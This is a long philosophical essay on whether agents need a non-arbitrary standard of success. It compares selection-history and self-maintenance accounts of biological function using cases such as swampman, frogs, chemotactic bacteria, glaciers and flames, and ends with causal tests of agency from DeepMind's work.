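In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen suggests that defenders of the selection account could attribute functions only to parts of living things. This correctly denies functions to the crystals if they are not alive, though Nguyen notes that Bedau himself later defended a view of life on which they are. Defenders would also have to explain why being alive matters. If it matters because things can go well or badly for living things, then selection is no longer the only source of the standard.

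The other option is to accept that the flaw has a function, in the limited sense that a later copy can fail to have the effect that made the flaw common. This is less of a problem for Butlin than it might seem, because crystals with functions would be in the same position as hearts. But the contrast between the glacier and the heart would no longer be one between lifeless and living things.

### Swampman and the first protocell

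Donald Davidson's swampman thought experiment, from 1987, can be used to test whether a history is necessary. Lightning strikes a swamp and destroys Davidson's body. By coincidence, it also turns a dead tree into an exact physical duplicate of him, which walks home and greets Davidson's friends. Davidson used the case to ask whether such a being could think or mean anything by its words, but the case also applies to functions. The duplicate's heart moves blood exactly as Davidson's did, but it has no ancestors, so on the selection account it has no function and would not be malfunctioning if it began to fibrillate.

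Millikan can answer that a theory of what functions are does not have to fit our reactions to coincidences that seem impossible. A liquid that looked and tasted like water would not be water if its composition were different. We see a function in swampman's heart because every similar heart we have come across had the usual history. This is a fair defence, but it assumes that history matters to functions as composition matters to water, which people who find the swampman case persuasive deny.

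Nguyen replaces the coincidence with an experiment biologists may actually carry out. He imagines the first artificial cell, "Eve", which scientists build from lifeless molecules. Eve has parts that store information, a container, and a "metaboliser" that takes in resources and uses them for growth and repair. If the metaboliser stops, Eve dies. Nguyen argues that the metaboliser's function is metabolism, although Eve has no parents and no history of selection.

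Nguyen uses another story to answer the objection that the function comes from the scientists' intentions. After a blow to the head, an expert called Alice confuses the part that carries out metabolism with the part that stores information. She can still assemble a cell, and she builds an exact duplicate of Eve, intending its metaboliser to store information. The duplicate still needs that part for metabolism, so Nguyen concludes that the part has a biological function Alice never intended.

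A selection theorist can say that a part may keep an organism alive without having that as its function. Nguyen admits that we can't always infer the function from the benefit. The first animal with a helpful mutation is in a similar position to Eve, since the mutation's benefit is a lucky accident until it helps to explain why later animals have the mutation. Even so, it is awkward to say that nothing has failed when the metaboliser stops and Eve dies. Shea's view makes this less awkward, because swampman's heart could acquire a function once its beating had helped to keep him alive. But no standard would apply to his first heartbeat, and it is unclear how many more he would need before one did.

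### Flies or dark specks

A frog raises a different problem, because it has a history of selection but that history fits more than one standard of success. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving objects. In the ponds where they evolved, most of these were flies or other edible insects. If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past a frog and the frog swallows it, the frog has succeeded by the standard of catching small, dark, moving objects, but not by the standard of catching flies.

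Sober's distinction rules out the heart's thump, because the thump played no part in keeping animals alive. It does not decide between the two descriptions in the frog's case, since both pick out steps on the way to survival. The eye responded to a dark speck, the tongue caught it, the speck was a fly, and the fly fed the frog. The same problem arises for Winning's mice, which could have evolved to detect hawks or only loud predators. Winning calls it a "generality problem" and argues that it also affects theories based on self-maintenance and Cummins's theory of present contributions.

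Millikan solves the problem by looking at what uses the eye's signal. The signal helped ancestral frogs only when the thing they swallowed was food, so swallowing a pellet is a failure. Neander looks instead at what the visual system itself can detect. A frog that snaps at a pellet has nothing wrong with its eyes or nerves, and a physiologist would describe them as detecting small, dark, moving things, so on her view the visual system has performed its function.

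The two answers are compatible if they concern different things. The visual system may have the function of detecting dark specks while the snapping has the function of getting food. In that case, when a frog snaps at a pellet, every part works but the behaviour still fails, as when a vole escapes a healthy fox. This leaves open whether snapping is for catching flies, catching insects or getting food, and some philosophers accept that several descriptions are equally correct. Observers may choose among these according to their interests, but they cannot make missing flies the function of snapping, because missing flies never helped a frog to survive. This choice is much narrower than the unlimited choice of rewards that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but it can still change whether a particular snap counts as a success, for instance if the frog catches an edible spider.

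### Whether history gives a real "supposed to"

A history of selection might explain why hearts exist without showing that they are supposed to do anything. David Papineau raises this objection in his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), although he uses selection in his own theory of what beliefs are about. He observes that human knuckles may have evolved partly for hitting people, but it does not follow that anyone ought to hit people with them. He accepts talk of "biological norms" if it means only that selection designed us to work in a certain way, but denies that such norms prescribe anything.

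Garson largely agrees. When he calls functions "normative", he means only that a trait can fail to perform its function, without implying any values or commands. Nguyen thinks this leaves out something essential, because in his view explanations that cite a thing's purpose are always partly evaluative. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, also uses value to explain why a woodpecker hunting for grubs has a goal and a pendulum returning to rest does not. Finding grubs is good for the woodpecker, whereas nothing is good or bad for the pendulum.

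A trait can succeed by the standard of selection without benefiting the organism that has it. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, the barbed sting usually stays in the skin and tears loose from the bee, which dies. The sting has still done what selection favoured, because bees that defended the nest in this way helped their relatives to reproduce. Anyone who thinks that success must benefit the thing that succeeds will therefore find selection insufficient as a standard.

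Butlin's principle requires only a non-arbitrary standard, and a history of selection provides one for the sting. But the standard cannot come simply from whatever explains a thing's existence. Past snowfall explains why a glacier exists, yet we don't conclude that the glacier is supposed to gather snow. Selection adds earlier instances that did better than their rivals because they had a certain effect, and we can compare a later instance with those instances. That is a good reason to treat the heart differently from the glacier. It doesn't give anyone a reason to want the heart to beat, but a theory of minimal agency doesn't need to provide one.

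### Verdicts on glaciers, organs and organisms

Glaciers have no function on the traditional selection account, because they do not copy themselves or pass on their features. A glacier in a shaded valley may outlast one in the sun, much as hard rocks outlast soft ones, and on Garson's broader theory only the definition of a population prevents the shade from giving the glacier a function. Glaciers in separate valleys barely affect one another, so the definition probably gives the right answer, which is that the glacier has no function.

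Organs are the account's clearest success, although it gives implausible results for organs without ancestors, such as swampman's heart.

For whole organisms, the account gives less than Butlin needs. Garson argues that functions belong to the features of a system, not to the system itself. A biologist would understand a paper on the function of zebra stripes but would be puzzled by one on the function of zebras. A fox's hunting is a feature of the fox, so it can have a function, and a particular hunt can fail to perform that function. The same is true of the fox's digestion, which we would not call an action. The fact that selection shaped an animal's parts and behaviour therefore does not by itself explain why the animal is an agent when its heart is not.

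## Standards that come from self-maintenance

A fox will soon die if it stops eating, breathing or repairing its tissues. The self-maintenance account takes its standards from this fact about the whole animal, whereas the selection account starts from the history of the animal's parts. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, describe the two as opposite orders of explanation. Selection theorists hold that a trait has a function because selection favoured it, while self-maintenance theorists hold that selection favoured the trait because it already met a need of the organism.

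### From needs to norms

A stone can lie in a field for a thousand years without doing anything to stay there. A cell that did nothing would fall apart, because its proteins decay and its membrane leaks. It lasts only by taking in energy and materials and rebuilding itself with them. Barandiaran and colleagues call this condition "precariousness". Their route from it to norms goes roughly like this:

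1. A cell's processes depend on one another. Its reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the reactions need.
2. This organisation can continue only within certain limits, which are the cell's viability conditions.
3. Some surroundings and activities therefore help the cell to continue, and others bring it closer to its end.
4. So there is something the cell ought to do, whatever it happens to be doing.

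Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell whose reactions speed up with heat. Above 57 degrees Celsius, the cell bursts because it makes waste faster than it can get rid of it. This limit depends on the cell's chemistry, not on an observer's choice.

This approach handles two cases that are problems for the selection account. A clay crystal persists without having to do anything, as a stone does, so no norm applies to it even if crystals undergo natural selection. The metaboliser in Nguyen's artificial cell, which has no ancestors, counts as failing if it stops working, because the cell currently depends on it.

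### The 2009 definition

Barandiaran and colleagues build these ideas into a definition of agency. A system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E (a coupling is a way in which the two affect each other) if and only if:

1. S is an open autonomous system in E. This means that:
   - S is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible, and any of which would run down if isolated from the network;
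   - E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects;
   - S depends on certain conditions, which S itself determines, and those conditions depend in turn on E.
2. S modulates C adaptively. This means that:
   - S alters the constraints that shape the coupling;
   - the alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

The network requirement determines where a system ends, independently of any observer. A bacterium's membrane is part of the bacterium because the membrane and the reactions inside sustain each other. The sugar around the bacterium affects it but isn't part of it, because the sugar would be there without the bacterium. This directly answers the worry of Abel and colleagues that someone always has to choose a system's boundary.

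On this account, a system has norms because it depends on certain conditions to maintain itself. A cell's chemistry determines which temperatures and foods it needs, its surroundings determine whether it gets them, and each way it could lose its organisation corresponds to a norm. To be an agent, the system must also do something about its situation. A cell that sat in warm broth and did nothing would have needs, and therefore norms, but would not be an agent.

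Because the definition applies to one coupling at a time, a bacterium can be an agent when it swims towards food but not when it drifts with a current. The definition also doesn't mention cells or metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues think that patterns of brain activity or social habits could also form self-sustaining networks, so they regard life as one of several possible routes to agency.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

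The standard example in self-maintenance accounts is a bacterium that swims towards food such as sugar, a behaviour called chemotaxis. *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long thin filaments called flagella. It alternates between "runs" in a fairly straight line and "tumbles" that leave it facing a random direction. It cannot aim at the sugar, but it detects whether the sugar concentration has just risen or fallen, and it tumbles less often while the concentration is rising.

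This is enough to get it up the gradient. Suppose it swims at a constant speed, and its runs last an average of two seconds towards the sugar and one second away from it (these figures are invented). After ten runs each way, it has swum towards the sugar for about 20 seconds and away from it for about 10, so it ends up about ten seconds' swimming closer.

Barandiaran and colleagues stress how little the bacterium has access to. An observer sees a cell moving up a gradient in space, but the cell detects only one quantity that rises and falls as its flagella turn, and it cannot detect that it has moved.

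The bacterium meets each part of the definition. Its metabolism is a network that would run down without sugar, swimming changes how much sugar reaches it, and the extra sugar keeps the metabolism going. A mutant that tumbled more often when the sugar was rising would be doing badly by a standard that comes from its own chemistry.

Suppose an experimenter replaces the sugar with a substance that triggers the same sensors but contains no usable energy. The bacterium climbs the gradient as before and starves at the top. This case resembles that of the frog that swallows a lead pellet, but a self-maintenance theorist can call the climb a failure because it didn't help this bacterium stay alive, without asking what helped its ancestors.

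### Degrees of success

Survival seems too coarse to be a measure of success. In a model that Barandiaran and Egbert trace to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, an organism's state is a point in a space of essential variables, such as food and water. The organism lives while the point stays inside a viable region and dies when the point leaves it. If the only norm is to stay inside, a starving fox does as well as a well-fed one, and a fox that fails cannot try again because it is dead.

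Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote the 2009 definition, proposed a remedy in 2005 that he called adaptivity. An adaptive system near the limit of its viability distinguishes tendencies that take it towards the limit from those that take it away, and acts to slow or reverse the former. If two cells that would die at 57 degrees are both at 50, and one is warming while the other cools, only the warming cell has a problem. It succeeds if it swims to cooler water. If it does nothing, it is already failing, several degrees before it would die.

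Barandiaran and Egbert consider this perhaps the most complete definition of adaptivity available, but they object that it leaves open how close to the limit is close enough to matter, and how to measure a tendency. They built a model to make these ideas exact. It reduces a cell to A, the concentration of the chemicals that make up its metabolism, and F, the concentration of food. Two units of A convert one unit of F into a third unit of A. The reaction can also run backwards, and A decays. With the constants they chose, A changes at the rate

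0.5 × F × A² − 0.075 × A³ − A.

Putting in some values shows how the cell's prospects depend on both quantities:

| Food (F) | Metabolism (A) | New A made | Lost to the backward reaction | Lost to decay | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

With food at 1.4, a cell that starts with A at 3 grows until A settles at about 7.6. A cell that starts with A at 1 dwindles, because it cannot replace its losses when A is below about 1.76. If food stays below about 1.1, every cell eventually dies, however much A it has.

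Barandiaran and Egbert call a cell's state viable if the cell will survive with food at its present level. In a precarious state, the cell is alive but will die unless food increases. The cell in the last row is precarious, and would recover if it reached food at 1.4 before its A fell below 1.76. In a terminal state, the cell is still alive but the food level can't rise fast enough to save it, for instance because the membrane limits how fast food enters.

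For each precarious state, they then work out the smallest steady increase in food that would return the cell to viability in time, and they call the resulting map a "normative field". A cell with little food but plenty of A has time, so it needs only a gentle increase, while a cell short of both needs a steep one. Behaviour follows the norm to the extent that its effects correlate with the field, so success comes in degrees and failure can be reversed.

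The field covers only precarious states, so it doesn't rank one safe state above another. The same equation could be used to rank safe states by how much A a settled cell can lose before it starts to dwindle. With food at 1.4 it can lose about 5.8 units, but with food at 1.2 only about 3.3. A well-fed bacterium that climbs towards richer food therefore widens its margin of safety, and it is reasonable to count that as doing better.

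### Whether the organism must register what is good for it

Barandiaran and Egbert distinguish processes that establish norms from processes that follow them, a distinction they take from the philosopher Georges Canguilhem. They criticise earlier models for covering only one of the two. Some took the limits of viability as given and studied behaviour, while others derived the limits from chemistry and left out behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert's model includes both by putting a metabolism inside a simulated body that swims by runs and tumbles.

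The two parts remain loosely connected, however. The rule for swimming compares the current food concentration with the concentration a moment ago, allows for some error, and makes the cell run if the result isn't negative. The rule doesn't include A, so a cell about to die swims exactly as a thriving one does. The metabolism therefore sets the norm but doesn't influence whether the cell follows it.

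Some cognitive scientists think this is not enough for a norm to guide behaviour. They hold that the organism must currently respond to the difference between better and worse, even if the behaviour turns out well or did so for its ancestors. People can fail to meet this condition too. High levels of radiation are bad for us, but we can't sense them, so the norm of avoiding radiation applies to all of us and can guide only people who have a detector.

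If this required an organism to be conscious of value or represent it internally, bacteria would probably fail. Under the weaker proposal, the organism only needs to be sensitive to local differences, much as a person may shift in a chair because of a vague discomfort without knowing its cause. No organism could track everything that affects its survival, but it can use a substitute, such as sugar concentration, provided that its own self-maintaining processes direct that use.

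The experiment with the useless attractant shows what this proviso adds. A bacterium with a fixed rule climbs the gradient until it starves, while one whose metabolism adjusted its swimming could stop climbing when it gained no energy. Barandiaran and colleagues use the second type as their example, since they specify chemotaxis that depends on metabolism. The requirement seems right for agency, which concerns what the organism itself does. But it is too strong as a condition for having a standard at all, because we can be doing badly in a radioactive room even if we don't notice.

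Experiments by the psychologists Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and their colleagues test the intuition with a non-living system. They put metal beads in a shallow dish of oil and apply a high voltage. In one run, the beads joined into a branching tree after about 40 seconds. Such trees repair themselves when damaged, move towards sources of charge and change shape to get round obstacles. This behaviour looks like an attempt to survive, but it also tends to increase the rate at which the system dissipates energy, which may fully explain it. The tree affects how charge spreads over the oil but not the voltage or the size of the dish, so it is unclear how far the tree directs its own behaviour and how far the experimenters do.

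### Functions from present organisation

The tree is one of many physical systems that keep themselves going while energy flows through them. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, start with all such systems and then narrow their account to living things. Their central idea is "closure", a causal circle in which a system's activity helps maintain the conditions that make the activity possible. They claim that closure explains why a process exists in terms of its effects, and also sets a norm for the process, since the system would cease to exist if the process went differently.

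A trait has a function, on their account, if and only if:

1. it contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system;
2. that organisation produces and maintains the trait;
3. the system is differentiated, which means that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets the conditions for having a function because it keeps blood moving, the body builds and feeds it, and the body has many other organs with other jobs. Oxygen fails the second condition because the body needs it but doesn't make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but not functional. A function need not be vital. People can live without sight, but a person who loses it has to reorganise how they move about and find food, which shows how much depended on the eyes.

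The selection account and the self-maintenance account usually agree, but they differ in two kinds of case. A trait that selection once favoured but that now does nothing has a function only on the selection account, while a new trait that has begun to help has one only on the self-maintenance account. The self-maintenance account also allows more side effects to count as functions. Mossio and colleagues allow that the sound of the heart might have a secondary function, because doctors use it in diagnosis and so help to keep the body, including the heart, alive.

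Malfunction is harder to explain from present organisation alone. A fibrillating heart no longer contributes to the body's maintenance, so it fails the first condition. It should therefore have no function, which would mean it cannot malfunction. Mossio and colleagues answer that the individual belongs to a class of systems in which bodies organised like this one depend on a heart that pumps. This correctly counts the heart as malfunctioning, but only by comparing the individual with others of its kind, much as a selection theorist compares it with its ancestors.

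### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame keeps itself alight by keeping the temperature high enough for burning, turning wax into vapour, and creating a current of air that brings in oxygen and removes waste gases. Mossio and colleagues' criterion for closure is met by both flames and hurricanes, but they also require differentiation for a system to have functions, which excludes both. However varied the chemicals in a flame are, they all combine to produce a single pattern that keeps the burning going. A cell, by contrast, makes separate structures that contribute in different ways, such as a membrane that holds its contents together and DNA that serves as a template for proteins.

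Closure is enough for a system to have norms, but its parts have functions only if the system is also differentiated. The parts of a flame therefore have no functions, though the flame as a whole is still "supposed" to keep burning. This means that closure does not limit standards of success to living things and their products.

It is also debatable whether a flame lacks differentiated parts. Its heat melts a pool of wax around the wick, and the pool supplies the fuel. The pool and the flame are in different places and do different jobs, and each depends on the other. Critics argue that the number of separate contributions in a system depends partly on how an investigator describes it, and Garson has objected that closure applies to many simple things that nobody considers alive. A defender can correctly reply that a cell has thousands of such structures that regulate one another, but this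 makes the difference between a flame and a cell one of degree.

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon describes a tighter form of mutual dependence. In his imaginary "autogen", a set of molecules speed up one another's production and release a by-product that assembles itself into a shell, which keeps the molecules from drifting apart. Either process, production or shell assembly, would soon exhaust itself alone. Together they stop before that point, and they can rebuild the shell if it breaks, whereas a blown-out candle cannot relight itself. But the autogen can do little except re-form, so it is a better candidate for an individual than for an agent.

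The 2009 definition has the same difficulty with flames. Burning, vaporising and the air current depend on one another, and none would continue alone. The current also changes the flame's exchange with its surroundings in a way that sustains the flame. A flame therefore seems to satisfy both clauses, read literally. But Barandiaran and colleagues add in their discussion that the system must compensate for departures from its norm. A flame short of oxygen burns lower and draws in less air, and it has no separate response to the shortage.

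### A glacier that keeps itself cold

A glacier also helps create the conditions it needs to last. Air gets colder with height, by about 6.5 degrees Celsius per kilometre on average, so the surface of a glacier 200 metres thick sits in air about 1.3 degrees colder than the air at the level of its bed. The cold preserves the snow, the snow turns to ice, and the ice keeps the surface high. If the glacier thins, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. The shrinking glacier described earlier would therefore last less than the century estimated from a constant rate of loss.

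This looks very much like closure. Matter constantly flows through the glacier, arriving as snow at the top and leaving as water at the bottom, and the overall shape of the ice helps the flow continue. If closure is enough for a norm, the glacier should keep its mass balance from falling below zero. The glaciologist who spoke of poor health would then be right and the shipping firm wrong, and Butlin could no longer use the glacier as an example of something that can't do well or badly.

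Differentiation helps only a little here. The upper part of a glacier gathers snow and the lower part loses ice, which doesn't look like a division of labour. But a glacier also carries rubble to its lower end, where a thick enough layer shields the ice from the sun. One could argue, with some strain, that the rubble is a part whose function is to shield the ice.

Di Paolo's criterion of adaptivity is better at distinguishing cells from glaciers. It requires a system near the limit of its viability to act to slow its approach to that limit. A cell does this, but a thinning glacier shrinks faster as its surface sinks into warmer air.

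Some changes stabilize a glacier. For example, a glacier retreating up a valley loses its lowest and warmest ice first, so the remaining ice is colder on average and the loss may stop. But a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also comes to rest, and Mossio and colleagues cite Bedau's objection that older theories of goals could not distinguish animals from physical systems settling into equilibrium.

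Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* offers a way to separate them. A system with a purpose reaches the same end by different means as circumstances change. For example, if a gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah chasing it would have turned left. The single-celled *Stentor roeseli* has several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches among them in a non-random order, whereas the glacier has no second method to switch to when the first fails.

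The self-maintenance account can exclude the glacier if it requires regulation as well as a causal circle. But then a system's dependence on its own activity is not enough to give it a standard, and the account must rely heavily on regulation to explain why a system has one.

### Needing to persist and ought to persist

Moving from what a cell needs to what it ought to do invites David Hume's objection that no description of how things are implies how they should be. A sandcastle needs to stay dry to last, but it has no duty to do so. Barandiaran and Egbert reply with an idea from Immanuel Kant, deriving the norm from what makes the system possible rather than from what it happens to do. They compare this norm to the rule against lying. If everyone lied all the time, communication would be impossible, so truthfulness is a condition for communication to exist at all.

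The comparison shows what the cell needs in order to continue, but not why it should continue. On Fulda's analysis of purpose, a means is required only given a goal. A cheetah has to turn left when a gazelle does only if it is trying to catch the gazelle. Likewise, the cell has to stay below 57 degrees only if its goal is to stay alive. The account therefore has to show that staying alive is the cell's goal, and not just one of two things that may happen to it.

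Mossio and colleagues answer that the cell exists because of what its activity achieves. In *On nature and normativity*, Moss and Nicholson (2012) attribute a similar view to Wayne Christensen, that norms rest on the form of organisation that unifies a living thing and so explains its existence. The cell therefore differs from the sandcastle, whose existence doesn't depend on its own activity. Life and death are also unequal outcomes for the cell, because its processes sustain its life, whereas death results from their failure.

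Critics can still say that theorists bring in a value judgement when they treat persistence as good. They are right if "ought" implies that the cell's survival is worth having, since no causal circle shows that. But Butlin's principle doesn't require survival to be worth having, either here or in the case of selection. Fulda raises a stronger worry, arguing that self-maintenance theorists give the causes of agency at the expense of explaining anything by its goals. If the circle of causes fully explains why the bacterium swims, it is unclear what we add by saying that it swims in order to live.

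### Acting at the cost of survival

An animal can do well or badly at something that kills it. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver to spawn, and die, and a honeybee can die from stinging. If the standard for an organism's activity is its own continued existence, both are failures, however well the animal does them.

Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function for the individual. They suggest that these traits have a function in a larger self-maintaining system, made up of successive generations, which produces the individuals that keep it going. They admit that no one has yet written a theory of such systems. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) returned to the problem two years later.

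Taking the standard from a larger system works well when that system is an organism. Cells between the fingers of a human embryo destroy themselves, and we can judge this by what it does for the embryo. This approach works less well for the salmon, because its lineage isn't an agent, so the standard would not belong to the agent doing the swimming.

Barandiaran and colleagues also allow self-sustaining patterns other than metabolism, such as habits. Each cigarette strengthens the habit of smoking, which leads to the next cigarette, so the habit has its own conditions for continuing, and these conflict with what the lungs need. This explains how an animal can act against its bodily interests and still meet a standard internal to it. But it doesn't explain the salmon's behaviour, because a salmon spawns only once and has no habit to sustain. Selection easily explains why reaching the spawning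 ground counts as success, but by the standard of its own metabolism, a salmon would do better to turn back and feed in the sea.

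## Whether agency is possible without a standard of success

Selection and self-maintenance give the salmon conflicting standards, but either would satisfy Butlin's principle that an agent must have a non-arbitrary standard of success. But several theories of agency seem not to require one.

### The argument for necessity

Butlin's support for the claim amounts to a short argument:

1. Every agent pursues at least one goal.
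2. If something pursues a goal, its activity goes well or badly according to whether it helps to achieve that goal.
3. So every agent engages in some activity that can go well or badly.

The conclusion follows only if "goal" means the same thing in both premises. In a weak sense, a goal is any end state that a system tends to reach. Many things have goals in this sense, but missing such an end state need not be a failure. DiFrisco and Gawne, in *Biological agency*, point out that animals and plants tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, yet biologists gain nothing by calling death their goal. A tortoise that lives to 150 has not failed by taking so long to die. In a stronger sense, a goal is what a system's activity is for. The second premise is then almost trivially true, but it is less obvious that every agent has such a goal.

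For human beings, the standard conception of action supports the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that people typically perform intentional actions for reasons, and a reason usually involves a goal. This allows for exceptions, such as someone who drums their fingers on a table for no reason. But this person still pursues goals at other times, so the example wouldn't refute the conclusion, only the stronger claim that every action has a standard of success.

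Biologists and philosophers of biology often build the first premise into their definitions. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, count a system as an agent if and only if it has a purpose, maximises the realisation of that purpose as its surroundings change, and is itself a cause of that realisation. The last condition excludes a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Every agent has a purpose on this definition, but that won't persuade anyone who defines agency differently. If "maximises" is taken strictly, a fox that hunts badly is not an agent, because it doesn't maximise its catch. The definition allows agents to fail only if they merely have to tend towards their purposes.

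Fulda's view that a goal makes certain means required supports the second premise. It also allows a hunt to be assessed both by whether the animal responded appropriately and by whether it achieved its goal. A fox that pounces at exactly the right moment has responded appropriately, even if it goes hungry because a hawk takes the vole first.

Butlin's conclusion follows only if we also assume that the goal is the agent's own and not one an observer assigned to it.

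### Acid and other inanimate agents

Alvarez and Hyman count acid as an agent because it has the power to dissolve zinc. Acid does not pursue anything, so if it is an agent in Butlin's sense, the first premise is false.

Alvarez and Hyman claim only that acid makes things happen, not that it has aims or can dissolve zinc badly. A chemist may complain that a weak acid works too slowly, but the chemist sets that standard. Alvarez and Hyman are therefore using a different concept of agency from Butlin's, and acid is not a counterexample to Butlin's claim.

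The philosopher Samir Okasha describes a narrower concept that is a more serious rival. According to Moss (2024) in *Concepts of Agency*, Okasha's minimal concept covers any activity whose source is internal, and it lacks the normativity of more demanding concepts. If a rat moves its paw towards a lever, the rat does something, whereas if a scientist moves the paw, something happens to the rat. We can draw this distinction without asking whether either movement succeeded.

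Butlin's claim is therefore false of agency in Okasha's minimal sense. But this concept also covers beating hearts and dividing cells, so it doesn't separate an animal from its organs. Internal causes are also very common. DiFrisco and Gawne give the example of a moon whose composition and viscosity affect how much the tides heat its interior, though nobody calls the moon an agent for that reason. Excluding hearts and moons requires a further condition, and Butlin claims that any adequate condition will imply a standard of success.

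### Fields that guide from outside and inside

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, propose a condition for agency that doesn't mention success. They start from a theory of goal-directedness in which a large field guides a smaller thing inside it. On their theory, light guides a sunflower as it turns to follow the sun during the day. The plant's own machinery turns it, but only the light carries information about where the sun is.

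They identify goal-directed behaviour by two features. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that path from different starting points. An external field can explain both, because it is present wherever the guided thing is. For example, a dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung has to leave the pile before other beetles steal the ball, and it uses polarised light from the sky to keep its course. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view overhead, the beetles could not navigate away from the pile.

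On this theory, a rock falling down a well is also goal-directed, though only minimally, because gravity guides it to the bottom. Babcock and McShea do not conclude that the rock is much of an agent, because agency also requires the guiding field to be inside the system. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach, one carried out by a rip current and the other leaving to escape noisy children. They suggest that in the second swimmer, a large pattern of brain activity that corresponds to wanting quiet directs a smaller motor centre within it, which directs the muscles. This swimmer is directing herself, because the guiding field and the parts it guides all belong to her.

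Agency in this sense comes in degrees. It generally increases with the number of levels nested inside a system and the number of such hierarchies operating side by side. A rock has almost none, a bacterium a little, and a beetle more.

In two cases, the theory seems to separate agency from success. Babcock and McShea hold that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, because nothing external guides its runs and tumbles there, even though it will eventually starve. They also attribute some agency to hurricanes, because the rotation of the whole storm directs the eye and the eye wall within it. They accept that their view removes some of the normative content of agency and regard this as a virtue.

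The wandering bacterium still has a standard of success, because it needs food and can search for it well or badly. A mutant that only tumbled would stay close to where it started and be much less likely to come across a gradient. The hurricane is a better candidate for agency without a standard. Mossio and colleagues would give it a norm because it helps maintain the conditions it depends on. But if that kind of causal circle isn't enough for a norm, the hurricane has some agency in Babcock and McShea's sense and no standard of success.

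But the same reasoning seems to apply to a glacier. Its ice flows as a mass and carries the boulders frozen inside it, so a larger structure directs the smaller parts within it. Babcock and McShea could accept that a glacier has a trace of agency. Their concept would then measure how much of a thing's direction comes from within, which is worth knowing but doesn't provide the line between agents and non-agents that Butlin is looking for.

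Their notion of control may also depend on a standard. They adopt a definition that Dennett attributes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, on which A controls B if and only if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. They use dice to distinguish control from mere causation. In a deterministic world, a person's hand movements determine how the dice land, but the person doesn't control the result. Yet changing the throw would often change the numbers rolled, so they have to explain why this isn't control under their definition.

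The obvious explanation for the thrower's lack of control is that they cannot get the numbers they want, but this measures control against a target. Babcock and McShea could avoid a target by saying that control requires changes to have regular effects, whereas tiny differences in a throw have erratic ones. But their own examples of imperfect control are a leg that doesn't do what its owner wants and a minivan that responds less well than a Porsche. Both examples compare what happens with what someone is trying to do.

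### Adapting to changed consequences

DeepMind's *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues, offers a test based on experiments. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it fails the test.

Their main example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right, but it may slip. Cheese is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. To see how the test works, suppose that the cheese is on the right 80 per cent of the time and that a mouse that slips ends up on the opposite side. (These details are invented.) If it slips 10 per cent of the time, heading right gives it a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 chance of cheese. The experimenter can then change the ice, or deliver cheese regardless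 of where the mouse ends up:

| Intervention | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse slips 10% of the time | 74% | 26% | Right |
| Mouse slips 90% of the time | 26% | 74% | Left |
| Mouse slips 90% of the time, but its position no longer affects the cheese | 80% | 80% | Neither |

A mouse that learns the ice is more slippery and switches from right to left passes the test. The last row helps to show what the mouse is pursuing. When its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, so the ice mattered only because it affected getting the cheese. The cheese affects nothing else in this model, and the method labels it the mouse's "utility" and the mouse's move a "decision".

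*Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on the same approach, says that a thermostat has a small degree of freedom too, because it can vary only the heater's output. But if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an ordinary thermostat would keep switching it on in a cold room. It responds to temperature but doesn't adapt its rule to the rule's effects, so on its own it fails the test.

The test assigns a standard of success to every agent it identifies, although it does not use that standard to identify them. The method labels something a decision when the policy behind it responds in the right way to changes in a utility, so these models cannot contain a decision without a utility. Kenton and colleagues also motivate their definition with the idea that an agent acts as it does because it expects a desirable outcome. Their theory supports Butlin's first premise, though partly by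 construction.

The method can find more than one standard in a single program. An actor-critic system has one part, the actor, that chooses outputs and another, the critic, that estimates how much reward each output will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate, while the critic's utility is how closely its estimate matches the actual reward. If an engineer changes the effects of the outputs but keeps the critic's estimates fixed, the actor's choices stay the same. Kenton and colleagues therefore model the system as two agents with different standards.

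It is less clear that the test identifies what counts as success. A perverse mouse that always heads for the side where cheese is less likely would also switch direction when the ice changes. The experiments would show that its policy depends on cheese, as an ordinary mouse's does, but not whether it is seeking or avoiding cheese. The direction of the switch wouldn't settle this either, because of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. A mouse that seeks cheese but chooses badly would behave the same way as one that avoids cheese and chooses well.

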